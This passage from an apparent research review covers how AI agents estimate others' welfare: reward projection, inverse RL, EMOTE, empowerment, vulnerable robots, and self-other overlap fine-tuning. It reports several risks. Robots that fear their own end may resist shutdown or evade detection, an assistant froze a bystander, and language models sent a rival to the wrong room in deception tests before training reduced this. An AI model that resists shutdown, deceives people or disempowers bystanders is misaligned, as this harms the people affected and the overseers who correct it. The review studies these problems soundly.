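Mohamed and colleagues tested unequal rewards directly in Clean Up, the river-cleaning game. Two of the five agents received a reward of 2 per apple, and the other three still received 1. The self-referenced agents couldn't see this difference, so they scored everyone's apples at their own rate, while the true-reward learners were told about it. The test covered benevolence, aversion to inequality, and a preference that fixes a ratio between an agent's own outcome and the others' average. All learners kept the settings chosen for the original game. The table gives the return of the poorest agent in each group.

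| Social preference | Self-referenced estimates | True rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 101 | 1 |
| Inequality-averse | 224 | 117 |
| Fixed ratio of own to others' outcomes | 121 | 16 |

The wrong estimates seem to have done no harm, since collective returns were similar for the two kinds of learner. The poorest agents did much better, but not because the estimates were more accurate. The same pattern appeared when all apples were worth 1, and probably has the same causes here, such as where the estimate enters the learning.

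No learner divided the apples by value. The agents that got a reward of 2 per apple ate about as many as the others, so they ended up with about twice the return. An equal split yields 1.4 units per apple on average, while giving all the apples to the two agents that valued them more would have yielded 2. Equalising returns would have meant giving those two half as many apples each as the others. The learners that knew the true rewards had enough information to make either of these splits, but they also divided the apples about equally.

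So the test can't show whether judging others by one's own rewards misleads an agent, as Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison agents would have to act on the difference between their own rewards and others' when they can see it. Mohamed and colleagues suggest using inequality-averse agents that are given the true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead, but the settings carried over from the original game did not include a strong penalty.

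The test was also mild, because it varied the size of a reward but never its sign or source. Every agent still wanted apples, so an agent that helped its peers eat always did them some good, even if it misjudged how much.

### A cat at a socket

Bussmann and colleagues' example of the cat and the wall socket is a harder case. Suppose the robot gets 1 for each step in contact with a socket and can hold another party against one, losing 0.1 per step for the effort. With a weight of 0.5, the robot expects a net 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4 per step from holding, whoever it is holding.

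| Party held against the socket | Its actual reward per step | Gain the robot expects | Actual change in the designer's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot that needs charge more | 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| An identical robot | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A cat that doesn't mind | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| A frightened cat | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The apple experiment corresponds to the first two rows, where the robot's mistake about size doesn't affect what it should do. Holding is a mistake when the party's actual reward is below 0.2. With the frightened cat, a robot that keeps holding indefinitely loses 60 units by the designer's standard, at a discount of 0.99.

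Making the robot care more doesn't help. The robot leaves the cat alone when the weight $w$ is below 0.1 and starts holding it when $w$ is higher, so the cat is safer with a selfish robot. A designer who noticed the robot treating cats badly and raised $w$ in response would make the problem worse. The robot's own records wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would list the cat as contented.

The failure is harder to notice when the other party's reward comes from a different source. The cat may love a sunny windowsill, but the robot scores it at 0 because sunlight has never given the robot any reward. If closing the blind saves the robot a little trouble, the robot will close it however much weight it gives the cat's estimated reward. In the apple test, every agent's reward came from the same event, and Mohamed and colleagues say that a model of one's own reward can't capture rewards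 that come from different events.

People can empathize with someone whose reactions are the reverse of their own, at least when told about the difference. In *How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?*, Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety showed volunteers in a brain scanner photographs of hands and arms being injected with a needle or touched with a cotton swab. According to the cover story, some of the patients had a rare disease that made a soft touch painful and a needle painless. When the volunteers imagined these patients' pain at a soft touch, the same regions were active as for ordinary patients in pain from a needle. When they imagined these patients getting an injection, which would hurt the volunteer but not the patient, regions associated with telling self from other and with cognitive control were also active. Lamm and colleagues conclude that people have to overcome their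 own strong reaction to understand someone who doesn't share it.

The volunteers could do this because they had read the patients' description, not because simulating the needle had shown them that it was painless. The proxy has neither the description nor a mechanism for overriding its first estimate. People without such information also make the robot's mistake. *Social drives 1* describes a "misguided sympathy" in which people want others to be in situations they themselves would like, and suggests that this is more common in people who pay little attention to others.

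### Golden, silver and platinum rules

Empathic DQN is loosely based on the golden rule, which asks people to treat others as they would like others to treat them. In *What Is Wrong with the Golden Rule?*, Tapper says the most common objection to the rule is that people have different values, and he quotes George Bernard Shaw's reason for rejecting it: "Their tastes may not be the same." A crude version of this objection is the broccoli problem, in which a host who loves broccoli seems obliged to serve it to guests who hate it. Tapper notes that the objection is limited, since the rule still applies wherever people want the same things. For example, the walkway robot is right not to push other machines off ledges, even if it is wrong about cats.

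Bussmann and colleagues also mention the silver rule, that people should not do to others what they would not want done to themselves. A robot could approximate it by projecting only negative rewards, so that the estimate becomes $\min(f_i, 0)$. The socket's reward of 1 then counts as 0 for the cat, and the robot leaves the cat alone. But the −1 for rain still counts for the duck, and a robot with a large enough weight would keep carrying ducks indoors, though the rule only forbids putting them out in the rain. To follow the rule properly, the robot would have to count only the harms it causes, by comparing what happens with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

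The silver version also depends on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale. In runs of fixed length, a robot that gets 0 at a socket and −1 everywhere else behaves the same as one that gets 1 at a socket and 0 everywhere else. But if the first robot projects only its negative rewards, it treats the cat as badly off everywhere except at a socket. The same problem arises in Bussmann and colleagues' cat game, where harm only ends a run of positive rewards. A silver-rule robot would have no negative rewards to project there, and so no reason to spare the cat. Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether the positive and negative forms of the golden rule differ, and Tapper agrees with Harry Gensler that each can be reworded as the other.

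The platinum rule, which is to treat others as they would like to be treated, gives the right answer for both the cat and the duck. But the robot has to know what they want, for example by inferring their goals from their behaviour, and the proxy was attractive partly because it didn't require that knowledge. What a party wants can also be bad for it. If a mouse wants poisoned bait, a golden-rule robot that has learned to avoid poison might do better than one following the platinum rule.

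A defender of the golden rule could reply that people want others to take their tastes into account, so the rule already requires them to take other people's tastes into account. This is a reasonable reading of the rule for people, but a robot designed this way would be following the platinum rule and would need the same information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* doubts that following the rule requires empathy at all, since people can rely on established conventions of reciprocity. A robot might similarly follow a norm such as not picking up animals without their owner's permission, which would protect the cat without any estimate of how it feels. But someone has to supply the norms, just as someone would have to supply a list of harms.

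### Whether harm carries over better than taste

Bussmann and colleagues expect the golden rule to work better for some rewards than for others. They argue that severe physical stress is probably bad for a wide range of agents, but two people may disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting. They expect rewards tied to one agent's task to carry over only narrowly. The claim about physical stress is plausible because almost any goal is easier to pursue with a working body. Being crushed would stop both a cat and a robot from getting what they want, even if the cat wants sunlight and the robot wants a socket.

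But they did not test the claim, because the same rule determines harm to both parties in their cat game. The argument is also about damage, while the robot learns about situations that have damaged it. Rain damages the robot but not the duck, and a long spell under water would kill the mouse but might do nothing to a sealed robot. Even when the robot is right about whether something is harmful, it may be wrong about how harmful it is. A robot with spare parts loses a few minutes of work when it breaks an arm, and if that is all its reward reflects, it will consider a person's broken arm a minor inconvenience. So the claim holds fairly well if the robot can recognise damage to another body as damage, but much less well if it only recognises the circumstances in which it was damaged itself.

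Bussmann and colleagues suggest labelling rewards by type, so that the agent can distinguish those that come from physical harm from those that come from its task. The designer could split the reward function into $R = R_{\text{harm}} + R_{\text{task}}$ and let the robot project only $R_{\text{harm}}$ onto others. Charging would then fall under $R_{\text{task}}$, so the robot would have no reason to hold cats against sockets.

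This would also give up much of the proxy's success, because most of the successful experiments with self-referenced rewards used task rewards (apples, batteries and an open door). For example, a robot that projected only harm would have hoarded the batteries.

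## Correcting the projection with evidence about the other

A robot that holds a cat against a wall socket has some evidence that it is making a mistake, because the cat walks away from sockets whenever it can. Suppose the robot starts out 90% sure that the cat likes sockets as it does, which is odds of 9 to 1, and that a cat that doesn't like sockets is four times as likely to walk away from one as a cat that does. By Bayes' rule, the robot divides the odds by 4 each time the cat walks away.

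The last column of the table gives the robot's expected gain per step from holding the cat, with the same weight of 0.5 and effort of 0.1 as before. A cat that shares the taste gets 1 per step at a socket, and one that doesn't gets 0.

| Times the cat has walked away | Odds that it shares the taste | Belief in sharing | Expected gain from holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 9 to 4 | 69% | 0.25 |
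| 2 | 9 to 16 | 36% | 0.08 |
| 3 | 9 to 64 | 12% | −0.04 |

After the third time, the robot lets the cat go. With a weight of 1 it would need to see a fourth.

Most of this depends on the factor of 4. If the cat is afraid of the robot, and the robot always stands next to the socket, the cat will leave whether it likes sockets or not. The factor should then be 1, and the robot should learn nothing about the cat's taste. The robot also needs the right hypotheses to compare. Albarracin and colleagues gave their Prisoner's Dilemma agents many hypotheses about a partner, each with its own values for how readily the partner cooperates, how it responds to the agent's moves, how consistent it is and how much it cares about the agent's payoff. The agents reweighted these hypotheses after every round by the same rule. But every partner had the same payoffs for the same outcomes, so an agent could discover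 that its partner was selfish but not that its partner wanted a different outcome.

### Guessing a goal with one's own policy

To update on what the cat does, the robot has to predict what a cat with each taste would do, and it can base these predictions on how it would act itself. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed an early method of this kind, called Self Other-Modeling. Each agent has a neural network that takes in the scene, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other's goal, and gives a probability for each action. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other's position and looks for the goal that makes the other's last action most probable:

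$$\hat z = \arg\max_z\, \pi(a_{\text{other}} \mid s_{\text{other}}, z)$$

In one test, two agents collect coins of three colours, and the game secretly assigns each agent a colour. To calculate their shared reward, the game squares the number of coins they have collected in each colour, adds the squares for the two assigned colours, and subtracts the square for the third. Four coins in each assigned colour earn 16 + 16 = 32, and two coins in the third colour reduce this to 28. Agents with the method collected clearly more coins in their partner's colour than in the third colour. Three kinds of learner that made no explicit guess at the partner's goal collected about equal numbers in the two colours, although two of them could predict the partner's next move about half the time.

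Across three games, the guessed goal was eventually correct in roughly 60–80% of episodes. In one of these games, agents competed for ingredients and only one could finish its recipe. Agents using the method won 75–80% of those games against the other learners, so inferring another agent's goal is evidently as useful for competing with it as for helping it.

The method requires the other to choose from a short list of goals that the agent has pursued itself, and to pursue them as the agent would. In the third game, one agent has to stand on a switch while the other walks through a door, and an agent could recognise its partner's role only after learning to play that role. Raileanu and colleagues still hope to relax the assumption that the other player is just like the self. A robot could use this method to work out which socket another robot is heading for. But if its list contains only sockets,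 it will have to interpret a cat walking to a sunny windowsill as heading for a socket.

### Inferring a reward from actions

A reward function can describe more than a list of goals can, because it can give weight to several events at once, positive or negative. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, infer the other's reward by inverse reinforcement learning. They train a network to predict the other's actions and treat its outputs as the other's action values, $\hat Q$. The reward for a step is then whatever the value of the next state doesn't account for:

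$$\hat R(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$$

For a machine on the walkway, stepping from B to C gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, and stepping from C to the charger gives 1 − 0 = 1. The formula therefore recovers the right rewards if the values are right. The method then expresses the reward as a weighted sum of listed events, such as eating a pellet or opening a door, and rescales the weights to the same total size as the learner's own weights.

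The learner trains on a mixture of its own reward and the inferred one:

$$R_{\text{symp}} = \beta R + (1-\beta)\hat R$$

Here $\beta$ changes with the situation, rising towards 1 when an action leaves the other much better off than the learner and falling towards 0 when it leaves the other much worse off. In a version of Pac-Man, the learner earned 50 for harming a ghost and lost 500 if the ghost killed it. In the smallest maze, $\beta$ averaged 0.27 when Pac-Man harmed the ghost and 0.86 when the ghost killed Pac-Man, so the learner had little sympathy for the ghost when it was the victim itself. The sympathetic Pac-Man harmed the ghost less often and won more often than a selfish one. Senadeera and colleagues suggest that always avoiding the ghost may be a simpler policy to learn.

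The inferred rewards were much less convincing than the behaviour. In two small grid worlds, the other agent wanted pellets and only the learner could open a door. The method gave opening the door a weight of 10.8 when the other agent was locked away from all its pellets, but −2.3 when only one pellet was behind the door. This is partly because the event covered only the moment of opening in the first layout but the whole time the door stood open in the second. The learner still opened the door fairly often in the second layout, because the method had correctly inferred that the other agent liked pellets. In the smallest Pac-Man maze, however, the ghost's inferred weight for an ordinary step was −257, nearly as bad as the −290 for being harmed.

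The way the method obtains $\hat Q$ may explain some of this. A network that predicts actions only has to get the differences between its outputs for different actions right, so every output in square C could be 5 too high without changing any prediction. The formula would then give the step from B to C a reward of −4.5 instead of 0.

Senadeera and colleagues let the two parties value events differently but still assume that one list of events covers both. If sunlight isn't on the list, they can represent a cat's love of the windowsill only as a weight on some other event.

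### Translating liquorice into chocolate

In *EMOTE* (preprint 2023, published at IJCAI 2024), Senadeera and colleagues return to self-simulation but change what the agent simulates. In their example, someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can't directly share a friend's pleasure in eating liquorice, but can imagine the liquorice as chocolate to get an idea of how much the friend is enjoying it. They define two agents as analogous if, for everything one values, there is something the other values to a similar degree.

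The method uses two networks. An imagination network takes the scene as the other agent sees it, $s_i$, and produces an altered scene, $s_e$. The altered scene then goes into a copy of the learner's own Q-network, which scores it as usual. Training adjusts only the imagination network, to reduce

$$(1-\delta)\,\text{CE}\big(a_i,\, \pi_{\text{learn}}(\cdot \mid s_e)\big) + \delta\,\lVert s_i - s_e\rVert_1$$

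where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. The first term is small when the learner, faced with the altered scene, would choose the action $a_i$ that the other agent actually took. The second is small when the altered scene stays close to the original. If the learner wants green pellets and the other agent turns left towards a red one, recolouring that pellet green satisfies the first term with little change to the scene. The learner's own value for a green pellet then becomes its estimate of the other's value for a red one.

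The tests used four games in which the other agent followed a fixed policy. In the assistive games, the learner could take a small penalty to step on a button and open a door that had either the other agent or one of its pellets behind it. In the adversarial games, the other agent could harm the learner, and the learner could harm it in return and earn a reward after stepping on a button. The table includes the earlier sympathy method and a hand-written rule that swaps the pellet colours and hides the button. The two EMOTE columns are for a network that alters the scene one square at a time and a network that alters it all at once.

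| Game and measure | Selfish | Sympathy | EMOTE, by square | EMOTE, whole scene | Hand-written swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other agent behind door: door opened | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| One pellet behind door: door opened | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Both collect pellets: learner harmed other | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Both collect pellets: learner won | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
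| Other only hunts: learner harmed other | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Other only hunts: learner won | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

EMOTE helped most with the single pellet and in the game where both agents collected pellets, but the learner still left the single pellet locked away more than half the time. Against an agent that only hunted, EMOTE did about as little harm as the older method, and its wins fell from 73% to under 50%. The published version adds a game with two other agents, whose pellets the learner was supposed to leave alone. EMOTE's considerate behaviour there was almost identical to that of one of the existing inverse reinforcement learning methods. Its inferred rewards were steadier, but it treated the other agents no better.

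People can inspect the altered scenes, which helps explain these results. In the adversarial games, the network usually reversed the button's status, turning a scene in which the other agent was in danger into one in which the learner was. The hand-written rule made this reversal perfectly, and the *EMOTE* preprint gives this as the reason the rule did less harm. With the single pellet, the network sometimes turned the button into one of the learner's own pellets. The other agent couldn't press the button, but it often walked towards the door just behind the button. The learner may therefore have opened the door partly because it wrongly inferred that the other agent wanted the button.

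A robot that fears nothing cannot understand a cat's fear by analogy, because no situation of its own corresponds to it. *EMOTE* acknowledges that its method would give a crude picture of an agent with richer goals than the learner's, and might fail when one agent collects things and the other explores. The two agents must also have the same actions and the same kinds of input, and the learner needs a new imagination network for each agent it models.

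The method also bases the intensity of the other's feelings on the learner's own. A cat that mildly dislikes sockets and a cat that is terrified of them may both walk away every time, so the first term of the training loss doesn't distinguish between them. The method gives both cats the value the learner attaches to its own nearest equivalent.

### Averaging over goals the other might have

If the robot can't tell what the other wants, it can consider many possible goals at once. Tong and colleagues do this in the grid world where people are trapped in vats. They generate random reward functions and let the agent learn an action-value function $Q_i$ for each from its own movements. The agent's reward for helping is then

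$$R_{\text{emp}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Q_i(s_{\text{others}},a) - Q_i(s_{\text{others}},\varnothing)\big)$$

where $s_{\text{others}}$ is the scene from the other's position and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The same functions, applied to the agent's own position, also provide a penalty for side effects.

Random goals lead to a rescue because most of them are easier to achieve with more room to move. Averaging over them therefore favours freedom, even though none of them is specifically about freedom. Suppose each square gives a random reward between 0 and 1 for every step spent on it. Someone stuck on one square gets 0.5 per step on average. Someone who can choose among $n$ squares can settle on the best one, which gives $n/(n+1)$ on average, or 0.9 for nine squares, ignoring the time it takes to get there.

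The agent freed the trapped person in at least 99.5% of the last training episodes in all four layouts with a person, including the two that required a detour. Empathic DQN, which projected the agent's actual task onto the person, did well only when the vat was close to the agent's own route. In a layout with an empty vat in the way, the agent left 99% of vats intact with the side-effect penalty and fewer than 1% without it.

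This test suits the method well, because being trapped is bad for almost any goal. When goals conflict, averaging over them gives little guidance. A robot that used random goals would improve in that it would have no reason to hold cats against sockets, but it would also have no reason to leave the blind open for a cat that loves the sun. The method also assumes that the same actions have the same consequences for both parties. Tong and colleagues make this assumption too, reasoning that everyone shares one environment. A robot could mistake a goldfish bowl for a vat in which the fish is trapped, and tip the fish onto the floor because the robot itself can move freely there.

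Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, start instead with a probability distribution over value functions that others might have. These can belong to agents with quite different abilities from the learner's. When the agent finishes its task in state $s'$, it receives an extra

$$\gamma\,\alpha \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

with $\alpha$ setting how much it cares. In the cat's case, $P(V)$ could be the robot's updated belief, with 12% on a cat that likes sockets and 88% on one that doesn't.

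In one of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' games, two agents are active at the same time, and each needs the only key to build a box. A selfish agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the other scores −123. Putting the key back lowers the agent's score by 1 point and raises the other's by 90, so the agent does it if it weights the other's reward at more than 1/90 of its own. If that weight is above 1, the agent lets the other use the key first, which lowers its own score by 8 more points and raises the other's by 8 more. These calculations assume that the agent has correct information about the other's rewards. The researchers leave open how to obtain a realistic distribution and how to compare agents whose rewards are on different scales.

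They also consider other ways to use the distribution. An agent could go by the lowest value that any possible function gives, which would protect the cat from the start. But the robot would then refuse to help even an identical robot to a socket if it gave any probability to that robot hating sockets. Another version gives no credit for making others better off than they were at the start. This solves the problem of the duck in the rain, since the robot gains nothing by carrying it indoors. But the robot would also gain nothing by rescuing someone already in a vat.

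### Keeping the other's options open

Since averaging over random goals mostly rewards freedom of movement, a designer could reward that freedom directly. One measure of it is empowerment, which is how much a party's actions determine what happens to it. Formally, it is the mutual information between the party's next few actions and the state it ends up in:

$$E = I(A_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s)$$

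If a mouse picks one of four moves at random and each takes it to a different square, its empowerment over one step is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the robot has boxed it in, every move leaves it where it was, and its empowerment is 0.

Du and colleagues proposed assisting people in this way in 2020. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that this approach sometimes worked better than inferring a person's goal and helping with that. Franzmeyer and colleagues used a simpler measure, the number of choices open to the other party. An agent trained with this measure can learn to open doors for someone without any external reward.

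Helping a user can cause problems when someone else is present. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed an assistant, a user and a bystander on 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random, with 100 layouts per row and standard errors of 2 to 5 percentage points.

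| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moved it. This counts as a loss because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box, so the percentages include failures to help as well as interference.

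The 96% is a reason for caution about every method that infers what one party wants. The assistant froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user, and Yang and colleagues suggest this removed a source of unpredictability from the user's path. The assistants that increased empowerment assumed the bystander would move at random when they calculated the user's prospects, so they probably had less reason to freeze it.

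In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues gave the assistant the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment as its objective. In 106 layouts where helping the user alone had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the combined objective increased it in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward under the combined objective.

An assistant that uses empowerment doesn't need to share the other's goals, but it does need to know what actions the other can take, and a mouse's possible actions are hard to list. It also assumes that control is good for the other. For example, a cat asleep in a cupboard would have more options in the hallway, so a robot assistant might wake it to move it there.

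### Behaviour alone doesn't fix a reward

The methods that infer a goal or a reward all assume that the other acts more or less sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much the inference depends on this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

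A cat that always walks away from sockets could dislike sockets and act on its dislike. It could also love sockets and always do the opposite of what it wants, or have no preferences and walk away out of habit. All three cats behave identically in every situation. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour. More observation can't help, because this is true even if the observer knows the cat's policy perfectly. Whatever the robot does for the cat, there is a reward function under which the result falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

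Preferring the simplest explanation probably wouldn't identify what the cat wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to reproduce the cat's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. "The cat does this, and its reward is always 0" is hardly longer than that description, while a realistic account of the cat's wants and weaknesses would probably be longer. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward adds only an instruction or two, so the explanation that a perverse cat loves sockets is about as simple as the explanation that a sensible cat hates them. The argument is partly informal because program length depends on the programming language, but any reasonable language should give much the same result.

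The Bayesian robot has the same problem. Suppose a sensible cat walks away from a socket 20% of the time if it likes sockets and 80% of the time if it doesn't, which gives the factor of 4. For a perverse cat, which acts against its own wishes, the two figures are reversed. If the robot considers sensible and perverse cats equally likely, three walks away are equally likely whether or not the cat likes sockets. Its belief that the cat shares its taste stays at 90%, and it becomes 89% sure that the cat is perverse and likes sockets, so it goes on holding the cat.

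A fairly weak assumption is enough to repair this problem. If the robot gives perverse cats a probability of only 1%, the same three walks reduce its belief in a shared taste to 19%, and further walks can bring it down to about 8%. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference needs some "normative assumptions" of this kind, which observation can't supply. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share such assumptions.

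*EMOTE* offers another answer. An agent that walks from A to B might be drawn to B or repelled by A, and the method chooses between these explanations by finding an imagined scene that would make the learner walk the same way. Many imagined scenes could produce the same step, although the published version describes the resulting reward as unique. The choice of scene depends on the requirement to change the original as little as possible and on the assumption that the two agents are analogous. The learner no longer projects its taste for green pellets, but it still projects how it pursues what it likes and how strongly it likes it.

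A designer can also use random goals or empowerment to avoid inferring a reward from behaviour, but both methods assume that freedom is good for the other, which observation can't establish either. Alternatively, a cat's owner could tell the robot that the cat hates sockets. That would help a great deal in practice, though the robot would have to assume that the owner is honest and understands the cat.

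The assumption of sensible behaviour is most dangerous when a party makes the same mistake repeatedly. The methods of Senadeera and colleagues can tolerate occasional random actions, but a moth circles a hot lamp night after night, so an inferred reward would make the lamp what the moth values most. A robot that cared about moths would leave the lamp on, and each further night of observation would make it more confident that the lamp was good for the moth.

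## Humans as seen by AI systems

People can explain what hurts them, unlike a moth burned by a lamp, and they are the party that designers most want a machine to treat well. Whether a machine can judge their welfare by putting itself in their place depends on what it shares with them. A robot has a body that can fall, break and run out of power, but it has few of a person's other troubles. A language model, a program that learns to predict text, has no body, but it has learned from more written accounts of pain and grief than anyone could read.

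### Giving a robot something to lose

In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots that must keep their internal conditions within safe limits, as living things do with their temperature. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they described the result as an artificial equivalent of feeling. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, applied the idea to harm in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). They argue that a machine that recognises feelings or performs sympathy without feeling anything itself will tend to behave like a sociopath, and that the remedy is to make it vulnerable. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable quotes Damasio as saying that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

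*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the kind of body this would take. The body has to be vulnerable, meaning that events can damage the parts the robot needs to look after itself. Yoshida and Man built a simple version of this into their open field, where an agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could no longer move to fetch food. The body also has to be mortal, meaning that the robot can enter states it can never leave, with no experimenter to reset it. A robot that lives with such states should learn to distinguish harm it can undo from harm it can't. For example, taking the lid off a glass jar is easy to reverse, unlike smashing the jar.

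This would help with one of the proxy's mistakes, which is that a robot with spare parts underestimates the harm of a person's broken arm. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 per step and has a discount factor of 0.99, so its future is worth 100. If it breaks an arm and can do nothing for ten steps while it fits a spare, it loses about 10. If it has no spare and gets half as much reward from then on, it loses 50. The robot without a spare will therefore give a person's broken arm about five times as much weight.

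It is much less clear that a vulnerable robot would care about anyone else. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that it would if it planned far enough ahead. Other agents can expand or limit its future options, so it has a reason to keep them functioning, and it may come to treat reliable partners almost as part of itself. But vulnerability alone was not enough in the experiments they cite. Yoshida and Man's agents helped a hungry partner only when the experimenters had coupled the two agents' drives. In another simulation, an agent gave up some of its own freedom so that a pet could move more freely. It had no explicit goal of helping, but its designers had included the pet's states in its representation of the world, which probably has much the same effect as coupling.

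Concern that depends on a person's usefulness also fails the people who need it most. Christov-Moore and colleagues give care of the elderly as one use for such robots, but a patient who can't get out of bed adds very little to a robot's future options, so a robot with only this reason to care would do better to look after the technician who repairs it.

A robot that fears its own end may also resist being switched off. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that a powerful machine with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares people's priorities. They offer no experiment on either point. Crable warns that threatening an AI with shutdown for bad behaviour could lead it to evade detection, and a robot that has learned to avoid terminal states would always have that incentive.

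### Battery loss, pain, grief and humiliation

*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) compares distress in living things to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, returning to its charging station. The comparison works fairly well for hunger, since in both cases a reserve runs down, the body cannot go on without it, and a fresh supply solves the problem. Exhaustion and overheating are similar, and a robot that had run out of power in a remote place would have some basis for judging a stranded hiker's situation.

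Human pain is harder for a robot to judge by simulating itself. A robot with damage sensors might learn to protect a bad joint, as people do, and use the same damage signal to judge people's injuries. But pain and damage don't always occur together. A patient under anaesthetic feels no pain from a deep cut, so a robot that relied on its damage signal might try to stop the surgeon. Someone with chronic pain may have no damage that a sensor could find, and the robot would consider them well.

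Grief is even harder for the robot to understand, because the nearest thing in its experience might be losing a helper that brought it power. If the helper was worth 1 unit per step and a replacement arrives after ten steps, the robot loses about 10 out of a future worth 100 or more. It would judge a widow's loss the same way, as a short gap in services that ends when someone else provides them. If she had also stopped eating, the robot would notice her low energy and bring soup. That would be kind, but the robot would consider the problem solved once she had eaten.

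When colleagues laugh at someone in a meeting, that person's energy, temperature and joints don't change, so a robot with drives for those quantities registers no harm. A drive for empowerment, which measures how much an agent can affect its future through its actions, doesn't help either, since the person's physical options are unchanged. A designer could add an internal variable for social standing, which might fall whenever people gave the robot less work. The robot could then recognise humiliation that leads to someone losing a job, but would still miss it when only the person's dignity suffers.

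A vulnerable body would help a robot better understand bodily emergencies, which may be most of what a rescue robot needs. A robot in a nursing home would have to deal with much grief and embarrassment, and it would learn almost nothing about either from running low on battery.

### Training a language model to represent itself and others alike

Language models have no battery, so researchers at the company AE Studio worked on the models' internal representations instead. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) start from evidence that the brains of unusually altruistic people respond to their own distress and to the distress of others more similarly than other people's brains do. Their method, self-other overlap fine-tuning, trains a model to process statements about itself and about someone else in a similar way.

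The training uses pairs of prompts that differ only in who they are about. In one pair, the model reads that it wants to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself, and then that Bob wants to steal the item and it has to suggest a room to Bob. Each prompt produces a set of numbers inside the network, called activations. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average squared difference between the two sets at one chosen layer:

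$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(A_{\text{self},k} - A_{\text{other},k}\right)^2$$

In the main test, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains an expensive item and another a cheap one. Both the model and Bob want to steal the expensive item, but only the model knows which room it is in, and Bob asks the model where to look. Carauleanu and colleagues count it as deception if the model sends Bob to the room with the cheap item. A model advising itself would name the right room, so a model that processes Bob's request the same way can be expected to name it for him too.

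An earlier workshop version of the paper by Carauleanu and colleagues used a loss that compared the model's output probabilities for the two prompts instead of its activations. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers in both versions. The training prompts did not cover the treasure hunt or the escape room, and before training every model deceived in at least 98% of cases in both scenarios.

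| Version and model | Burglar, before | Burglar, after | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop: Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 95.2 | 15.9 | 57.8 | 94.6 |
| December 2024: Mistral, 7 billion | 73.6 | 17.3 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| December 2024: Gemma, 27 billion | 100 | 9.4 | 0 | 6.6 |
| December 2024: CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

The drop in the burglar test is large in every row, and asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The two larger models' honesty also carried over to the new scenarios. Mistral's carried over only partly, and which scenario it improved in more depended on the version of the method. General ability hardly changed in Mistral and fell slightly in the larger models, from 8.81 to 8.40 and from 8.96 to 8.5 on a standard ten-point test of conversation.

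However, all the scenarios have much the same structure. There are two places, one is better, and a rival asks which. A model could pass by learning to name the place with the valuable thing, and Carauleanu and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained directly to do that. The models are also far weaker than those in wide use in 2026.

The test also doesn't require the model to work out how Bob is faring, because Bob wants exactly what the model wants and the same advice suits both. Suppose instead that one room contains a peanut cake, the other contains an apple, and Bob is allergic to peanuts. A model that processed Bob's request just like its own could send him to the cake. Carauleanu and colleagues checked whether the models could still tell themselves apart from Bob by asking where Bob would think an object was when he and the model had seen it in different places. Two of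 the models always answered correctly, and the largest did so 95.2% of the time. However, this check didn't test whether the models could account for needs different from their own, which estimating welfare also requires.
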